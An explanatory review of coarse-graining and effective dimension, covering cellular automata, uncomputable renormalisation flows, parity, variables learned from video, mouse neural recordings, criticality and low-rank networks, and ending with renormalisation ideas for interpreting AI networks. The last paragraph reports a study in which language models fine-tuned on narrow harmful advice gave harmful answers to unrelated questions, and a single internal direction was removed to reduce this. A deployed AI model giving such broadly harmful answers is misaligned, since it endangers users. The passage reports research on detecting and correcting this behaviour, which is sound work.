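The 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. They suspected that they failed because their computers were too slow. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules have a summary with two labels, compared with one in 16 million four-state automata chosen at random. They think the difference arises because the original rules are simple, and a short local rule affects how blocks of any size behave. They conclude from further experiments that almost every automaton has a summary if the blocks are large enough. Part of this evidence consists of blocks that never appear, as in rule 110, so it doesn't show that the summaries would be informative.

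Larger searches have not settled which rules lack a summary. Two labels can be assigned to blocks of seven cells in 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, ways. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, avoided checking most of them by abandoning a set of labels as soon as it led to a contradiction. They found 56 new coarse-grainings between elementary rules with blocks of five and six cells but none with blocks of seven, and the same 16 rules still had no known summary. Dzwinel and Magiera searched without fixing the new rule in advance and, according to *Computational Hierarchy of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2021), found that only rules 30 and 45 and their negations seem to have no summary. Nobody has proved that larger blocks would also fail for these rules.

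Rule 30 is the best known of these. Even simple questions about it are open, such as whether the column of colours below a single black cell ever starts to repeat. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) gives a proof that the column never becomes constant, but it could still settle into a longer repeating cycle.

### A flow that no algorithm can predict

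Renormalisation is meant to reveal a system's large-scale behaviour by repeating a simple step. *Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows* (Watson, Onorati and Cubitt, 2021) constructs a case where the final result cannot be computed, even though every step is easy to calculate.

The system is a grid of quantum particles that interact only with their neighbours. The interactions depend on a number, φ, which encodes the input to a universal computer, and the lowest-energy state of the grid contains a record of the computer's run. Whether the system has an energy gap, a minimum energy needed to disturb it, depends on whether the computation ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every input whether a computation will stop.

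The flow that Watson and colleagues constructed always ends at one of two fixed points. One resembles an Ising magnet in a field and has a gap, and the other resembles a critical magnet and has none. Two systems with different values of φ can stay close together for an enormous number of steps and then suddenly diverge, and no algorithm can calculate in general when this will happen. Even knowing φ exactly isn't enough to calculate where the flow goes. This makes it less predictable than a chaotic flow, which magnifies small errors in the starting parameters but can still be calculated if they are known exactly.

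Both possible endpoints have simple descriptions, but we cannot always determine which one applies. The result rules out a general method that takes any list of local interactions and reliably returns the large-scale theory. We can infer little from it about ordinary materials. Watson and colleagues call their system "highly artificial", because each particle has an enormous number of possible states and the interactions depend on the length of φ in binary as well as on its value. They suggest looking for the same behaviour in more natural systems.

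### Parity

A short summary can exist and still be very hard to find. However long a list of bits is, its parity is a single bit, which is 1 if the list contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Suppose the list consists of 1,000 fair, independent coin tosses. Someone who sees 999 of them still has no information about the parity, because the last toss is equally likely to change it or leave it alone. If the coins are biased, the other tosses do help. When each toss has a 10% chance of being 1, seeing 999 of them provides about half a bit of information about the parity.

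Parity can also be a closed variable, and Rosas and colleagues use it to coarse-grain two cellular automata. Under rule 150, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of the three cells in its neighbourhood are 1. On a ring, every cell belongs to three neighbourhoods, so it counts three times in the new total and the parity doesn't change. Under rule 60, every cell counts twice, so the parity is 0 from the first step onwards.

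If a ring of 1,000 cells starts in a random state, rule 150 keeps scrambling it, but its parity stays the same. Most of the methods described so far would miss this, because at any one moment the cells are uncorrelated, all the modes have the same variance, and no block contains information about another. The parity is not a natural latent, because it can't be recovered from only part of the ring.

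The search is harder when only some of the cells matter. With 1,000 cells, there are about 10^301 subsets whose parity might be the right summary. With error-free observations of the summary's value, slightly more than 1,000 are enough to identify the subset, because each one provides an equation and a computer can solve the equations quickly. If 10% of the observed values are wrong, about 1,900 observations still contain enough information to identify the subset, but no known method can find it in a reasonable time. Cryptographers have designed codes that rely on this difficulty.

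Parity is small and closed, but it does not survive microscopic changes. If an instrument misreads each of 1,000 cells with a probability of 0.1%, it reports the correct parity only about 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. On average, the same errors change the proportion of black cells by at most about 0.1 percentage points. An observer with ordinary instruments would therefore get little use from parity even after discovering it.

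## What do measurements of brains, networks and machines show?

A successful search for a short summary is more informative than a failed one, which proves little because parity can be a closed variable that no practical search would find. Researchers have tried to count the variables needed to describe real systems, starting with pendulums, for which they already knew the number.

### Counting variables from video

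Two numbers, the angle and the angular velocity, describe a swinging pendulum. A colour video of 128 by 128 pixels records 49,152 numbers per frame, but no single frame shows how fast the pendulum is moving. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried to find how many variables describe a system from such videos, without giving the computer any physics. They tested nine systems, including several pendulums, a lava lamp, an inflatable "air dancer" and a fire.

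Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to take two consecutive frames and predict the next two. The network had to pass its information through a bottleneck, a much shorter list of numbers. In principle, the right length is that of the shortest list that still allows prediction, but training broke down long before the list got that short. They therefore kept a longer list and treated each pair of frames as a point in a space with one coordinate per number. If the points lie along a curve, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours within it. On a surface, it multiplies the number by four, and in d dimensions by 2^d, so counting neighbours gives an estimate of d. A second network then compressed the list into d variables.

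The method correctly found two variables for a single pendulum, four for a rigid double pendulum and six for a double pendulum with an elastic arm. Columbia University's 2022 announcement gives eight for the lava lamp, eight for the air dancer and 24 for the fire. Nobody knows the correct numbers for the last three systems, and Chen and colleagues claim only that the ranking is reasonable.

The agreement for pendulums is less exact than it looks, because Chen and colleagues rounded each estimate to the nearest even number, reasoning that positions and velocities come in pairs. The announcement puts the unrounded estimate for the rigid double pendulum at 4.7. The rule would also give a wrong answer for systems with an odd dimension, such as the wake behind a cylinder in a flowing fluid, for which *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) lists a dimension of three.

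Large counts are also much less reliable than small ones. If 10,000 points fill a 24-dimensional region evenly, shrinking the radius by about a third reduces the number of neighbours from 10,000 to one. The nearest points are almost as far away as the others, which makes it hard to distinguish 24 dimensions from 20 or 30. The camera also can't record anything invisible, such as the temperature inside the lava lamp, unless it affects later frames.

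The variables themselves contain useful information. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to convert the two variables for the single pendulum into its angle and angular velocity, with typical errors of 6 degrees and 43 degrees per second. The errors were 20 degrees and 135 degrees per second when they used the two strongest modes of the original list of 8,192 numbers instead. Those modes are weighted sums, and they missed much of what a nonlinear summary could keep. But the conversion needed examples with known angles and velocities, which nobody would have for an unfamiliar system. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* found that variables learned without extra constraints were badly disorganised, and added constraints that make them change smoothly.

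Using few variables also made long forecasts more stable. For the double pendulums, forecasts that passed through 64 or 8,192 numbers at each step soon blurred or lost the pendulum. Forecasts that passed through only four or six variables kept showing a recognisable pendulum, because they had less room to drift into impossible states. But they were less accurate over a single step, so Chen and colleagues got the best results by using the larger set of numbers for several steps and then the smaller set for one step.

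### Ten thousand neurons in a mouse

Neuroscientists have often found that a few modes account for most of the activity they record while an animal performs a simple task. The small number of conditions in such a task partly explains this. Suppose a monkey reaches for one of eight targets, and researchers average each neuron's activity at a given moment over many reaches to the same target. The averages form eight points, one for each target, and eight points fit in seven dimensions however many neurons the researchers record.

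Carsen Stringer and colleagues largely avoided this limit in 2019 by showing mice about 2,800 photographs while recording about 10,000 neurons in the primary visual cortex. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (Pospisil and Pillow, 2024) describes the experiment and reanalyses its data. Each mouse saw every photograph twice. The response to a photograph should recur while random activity differs between showings, so Stringer and colleagues could estimate the variance due to the photographs alone. They concluded that the variance of mode k was proportional to about 1/k, the broad spectrum in which it takes thousands of 10,000 modes to reach 90% of the variance.

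They explained this spectrum as a compromise. Responses carry more information if they spread over many modes, but they also have to be smooth, meaning that similar pictures produce similar activity. If the pictures differ in d independent ways, smoothness requires the variance to fall faster than k^−(1+2/d). For 10,000 modes that follow this limit exactly, the numbers are:

| Independent ways in which the pictures differ | Limiting spectrum | Modes for 90% of variance |
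|---|---|---|
| 1, such as the angle of a striped pattern | 1/k³ | 2 |
| 2 | 1/k² | 6 |
| 4 | 1/k^1.5 | 51 |
| very many, as in photographs | 1/k | about 3,760 |

An experiment with striped patterns could therefore find two modes in the same neurons whose responses to photographs need thousands. But the result depends on more than the images. The review *The fractal brain* notes that the power law does not necessarily depend on the images' spatial statistics.

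Pospisil and Pillow found that the original method gives biased estimates when the random activity is strong. Their method fits the spectrum to unbiased estimates of its moments, which are averages of powers of the variances. In all seven recordings, two power laws fitted better than one. The variance of the kth mode falls as about k^−0.5 over the first ten modes and about k^−1.2 after that. The first ten modes hold about 30% of the variance, and it takes an average of 357 modes to reach 75%, compared with 902 for a 1/k spectrum.

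Another measure of dimension gives the opposite comparison. The participation ratio is

(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances).

The participation ratio equals 10 for ten equal modes and 1 if a single mode has all the variance. For 10,000 modes with a 1/k spectrum, it is about 58. Pospisil and Pillow found that the participation ratio of the visual cortex was 1.68 times as high as a 1/k spectrum would predict, even though the cortex needed fewer modes than that spectrum to reach 75% of the variance. The ratio is high because the first ten modes have similar variances and the long tail has little effect on it. The published version of the study, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), describes the activity as substantially lower-dimensional than earlier work suggested. This is true of the number of modes needed to reach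 75% of the variance, but that number is still 357.

The strongest modes are still useful summaries. Pospisil and Pillow found that the ratio of the response to the pictures to the random activity was at least 4.9 times as high for the first ten modes as for the average neuron. Models of vision also predicted the modes better than they predicted single neurons. Some modes respond to familiar features such as stripes of a certain width, but in many recordings the standard models explained less than a quarter of the variance of the strongest mode.

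Studies of other species also report broad spectra. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found an exponent close to one in monkeys, but from only 166 neurons, which may be too few for a reliable estimate. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports a power law across nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions. After aligning responses across people, it found that they shared these dimensions, including many with little variance. If so, different people's brains can represent images in the same way without that representation being low-dimensional.

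### Does the count level off?

A better test is whether the number of variables keeps growing as researchers record more neurons. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, found that in small groups of rat neurons the number of variables grew in proportion to the number of neurons. It grew more slowly while the rats were responding to a stimulus than between stimuli. *Stimulus-Driven Population Activity Patterns in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* reports recordings of 61 neurons in one monkey and 81 in another as they watched movies of striped patterns, natural scenes and noise. The movies ranked in the same order by number of variables when the analysis included fewer neurons, so comparisons between stimuli can be reliable even when the absolute counts are not.

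Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, explain why the growth should slow down in larger groups. For N neurons, the participation ratio is

D = N / (1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²)).

Here m is the average covariance between neurons, s is how widely the covariances vary from pair to pair, and v is how widely the neurons' variances differ, all relative to the average variance. Suppose v = 1, m = 0 and s = 0.03, so the covariances are very weak and average zero. Then D is about 48 for 100 neurons, 345 for 1,000 and 909 for 10,000, and it can never exceed 1,111. Without any covariances, D would be 5,000 for 10,000 neurons and would grow without limit as more neurons were added.

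Dahmen and colleagues applied this formula to 26 recordings of 125 to 520 neurons in the visual cortex of mice viewing a blank grey screen. They estimated that D levels off by a few thousand neurons, assuming that covariances in a larger group would resemble those in the recorded one. To test the assumption, they recorded more than 10,000 neurons in another part of the cortex and extrapolated from 275 of them. The extrapolated values agreed well with direct measurements.

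A few strong inputs shared by all the neurons would mainly raise the average covariance, m. But within periods of steady activity, s was more than 90% of s + m. Dahmen and colleagues attribute this to strong connections among the neurons themselves, which create many weak correlations, both positive and negative. The activity thus has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, but not because the neurons all follow a few global variables.

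The participation ratio can stay bounded even when capturing most of the variance takes a very large number of modes. If the spectrum that Pospisil and Pillow found for photographs continued unchanged in an unlimited number of neurons, its participation ratio would be about 120. It would still take about 2,700 modes to reach 75% of the variance and about 260,000 to reach 90%. These figures extrapolate far beyond the data. Dahmen and colleagues report that measures based on explained variance level off similarly in their own analysis.

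None of these counts tests closure. *The fractal brain* points out that analyses of average responses to briefly shown pictures ignore how activity changes over time. Ten modes might reconstruct much of the activity at one moment without predicting the activity a second later.

### Coarse-graining the hippocampus

A brain could also have simple statistics without having a short state. In *Coarse-graining, fixed points, and scaling in a large population of neurons*, Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2018) looked for such statistics in 1,485 cells of the hippocampus, a region involved in navigation, as a mouse ran along a virtual track. Because neurons there have connections as long as the whole recorded area, the team paired the most strongly correlated cells rather than physical neighbours. They added up the activity of each pair, rescaled the result and repeated the procedure, which gave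 clusters of 2, 4, 8 and eventually 256 cells.

The activity of large clusters approached an exponential distribution, and the distribution changed surprisingly little as clusters grew. If the cells were nearly independent, it would have approached a bell curve. The probability that a cluster of K cells is silent fell as e^(−aK^0.87), whereas independent cells would give e^(−aK). A cluster of 256 cells is silent about as often as 124 independent ones. Activity also changed more slowly in larger clusters, but the time this took grew only as K^0.11, a factor of 1.7 between one cell and 128. The exponents agreed in three mice, even though no two mice have the same network of neurons.

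These results resemble a renormalisation flow towards a critical fixed point. They would allow a theory with few parameters, but not a short description of the state. Meshulam and colleagues likewise write that any simplification comes from the flow through the space of models, not from reducing the number of variables. Within a cluster, the variance of mode k was proportional to (K/k)^0.71, so capturing 90% of the variance takes about 70% of the modes, whatever the cluster's size. Given the stated error of 0.15 in the exponent, that share could be from about 47% to 79%. The power law also covers only a little more than a factor of ten in rank, which is a short range for measuring an exponent.

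In 2011, Thierry Mora and William Bialek, one of Meshulam's co-authors, reviewed similar signs in neurons, proteins and flocks of birds, and proposed that many living systems operate near critical points. Other researchers have looked for neuronal avalanches, bursts of activity that resemble the avalanches in the sandpile model. Capek, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Parabolic avalanche scaling in the synchronization of cortical cell assemblies*, found that the size of avalanches in the mouse cortex grows as the square of their duration, so a burst that lasts twice as long is four times as large. They regard this as a sign of criticality.

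### Hidden inputs that look like criticality

In 2014, David Schwab, Ilya Nemenman and Pankaj Mehta showed that the frequencies of a system's states can follow Zipf's law, one of these signs of criticality, even if the system isn't tuned to a critical point. This can happen when many parts of the system respond to the same unrecorded, fluctuating input.

Suppose each neuron in a cluster fires independently, with a probability proportional to how alert the mouse is. As the cluster grows, the randomness of individual neurons averages out, and the share of neurons that fire increasingly depends on alertness alone. If alertness has an exponential distribution, so does the activity of a large cluster, and adding neurons never turns it into a bell curve. If alertness changes slowly, large clusters will seem to change more slowly than single neurons.

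Mia Morrell, Audrey Sederberg and Nemenman simulated neurons that were independent except for a few shared, slowly changing inputs. When they applied Meshulam and colleagues' procedure to the simulated activity, they found similar power laws. In 2024 they reported that hidden inputs can also produce power laws in avalanches, again without precise tuning.

Meshulam and colleagues had already ruled out one simple explanation of this kind. Many hippocampal neurons are place cells, which fire only when the animal is in a particular spot, so the mouse's position is an input they share. When they simulated cells that depended on position but were otherwise independent, the simulation did not reproduce the power laws. Position alone is therefore not enough, but other inputs such as running speed or attention could still be responsible.

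The two explanations have opposite implications for abstraction. In a critical network, no short list of variables makes distant parts independent. If a few hidden inputs cause the correlations, those inputs are such a list, just as the severity of the epidemic is in the insurance example. Recording the suspected inputs would help to decide between the explanations, because if the neurons become independent once the inputs are known, criticality isn't needed to explain the correlations.

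Stimulating neurons directly is another test, because a shared input can't explain activity that the experimenter causes. Ribeiro, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of cortical ensembles without cooperative amplification*, used light to activate between one and 16 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice. The response of the surrounding network grew less than proportionally with the stimulation, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.285, which they consider consistent with a two-dimensional system near a critical point. They found no threshold at which activating several neurons together had an extra effect. This is better evidence for collective behaviour than passive recordings can give, but one exponent is not enough to establish a critical point, and the visual cortex may differ from the hippocampus.

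### When a few patterns of connections are enough

In a Hopfield network, five stored patterns gave a closed description with five variables because the connections had a simple structure. In 2024, Vincent Thibeault, Antoine Allard and Patrick Desrosiers examined a general form of this idea, which they called the low-rank hypothesis. They wrote a network's connections as a matrix W and split it into patterns of influence. Each pattern of influence adds up signals from the units using one set of weights and distributes the total using another. Its strength is a singular value of W. If r singular values are non-zero, W has rank r.

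To see why low rank can shorten the description, suppose that the activity x of the units obeys

x′ = −x + W f(x),

where f is applied to each unit separately. The input W f(x) is always a combination of r fixed patterns. Any part of the activity outside these patterns receives no input and decays as e^(−t). After a few units of time, r numbers fix the activity of every unit and therefore also fix the next input, so they form a closed description. With r = 3, three variables can replace a thousand.

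This depends on the units as well as the connections. Suppose W has rank one, but each unit's activity decays at its own rate. All the units receive the same signal, up to a constant factor, but each retains it for a different length of time. The signal's current strength therefore no longer determines the units' activity, and the reduced equation must also include the signal's past values.

Thibeault and colleagues found that the singular values of many real networks fall rapidly, and showed that this limits the error of a reduced description. A drawback is that the reduction can turn interactions between pairs of units into interactions among three or more of the new variables.

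Singular values do not fall rapidly in every network. In the earlier example of two groups of ten nodes joined by a single link, the two largest singular values account for about 89% of the sum of the squares of all the singular values. In a random network of 1,000 nodes with ten links each, the largest singular value is 10 and nearly all the others are spread between 0 and 6, so the largest accounts for only 1% of the sum. The rapid fall is therefore an empirical finding about the networks researchers have collected, and each new network has to be checked.

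Even a rapid fall does not guarantee low-dimensional activity, because weak patterns can matter if the system is close to an instability, where small inputs have large effects. Dahmen and colleagues argue that the mouse cortex is in this regime, so small changes in its connections can change the dimension of its activity considerably. The dimension also depends on how often certain arrangements of connections between two or three cells occur. Dahmen and colleagues found these arrangements in data on more than 32,000 pairs of neurons from mice and humans.

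### Renormalisation for artificial neural networks

Artificial neural networks should be easier to study than brains, because researchers can record every unit and repeat any experiment. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using renormalisation to understand what happens inside trained networks. The aim is to build tools that group fine details into larger features and give a limit on how much the discarded details could change the network's behaviour. The paper sets out a research programme and doesn't yet offer such a guarantee. It also doesn't claim that neural networks are renormalisable in the strict sense used in physics.

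Greenspan and colleagues' clearest example is diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. In a typical photograph, variance falls roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency, whereas the noise is equally strong at every frequency. Doubling the noise's amplitude therefore roughly halves the highest frequency still visible. Noise erases fine details first, much as forming blocks does in renormalisation. But a diffusion model also learns to put plausible details back, which a renormalisation step can't do, and Greenspan and colleagues accept that the parallel is incomplete.

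Language models have no equally obvious scale. One candidate is the length of text over which a feature persists, since the topic and the speaker's identity last for many sentences while grammar changes from word to word. Another is the strength of the modes in the network's internal activity. Greenspan and colleagues expect the right scale, if there is a single one, to combine several such measures. They also need to define which parts of a network are close together. Meshulam and colleagues used correlation to define closeness in the hippocampus, but grouping correlated units in a language model could combine features that affect its output differently.

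The programme also relies on a conjecture that a trained network has a finest level of detail, set by its data, design and training. Greenspan and colleagues want interpretability tools to stop at that level. As partial support, they cite gaps in some spectra and directions in which a network's internal activity hardly varies. This evidence is suggestive at best, because something that varies little can still have a large effect, as the ship's rudder does.

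Sparse autoencoders show why a stopping point is hard to find. They describe a network's internal activity with a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. When researchers enlarge the dictionary, a feature for "scientist" may split into separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues compare this to the way quantities that look identical at a coarse scale separate at a finer one. Because features can split, researchers can't take the size of a dictionary as a count of the network's variables.

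A single behaviour of a trained network can have a very short summary. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained versions of a 14-billion-parameter language model on narrow sets of harmful advice, and these versions then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions too. From one version, they took a single direction in the internal activity, which is a weighted sum of the model's units. Removing this direction from other versions, including some trained on different advice, greatly reduced the harmful answers. The direction works somewhat like an order parameter for that behaviour. However, they chose the behaviour first and then looked for a direction that tracked it, so their result doesn't show how many variables are needed to describe everything else the model can do.
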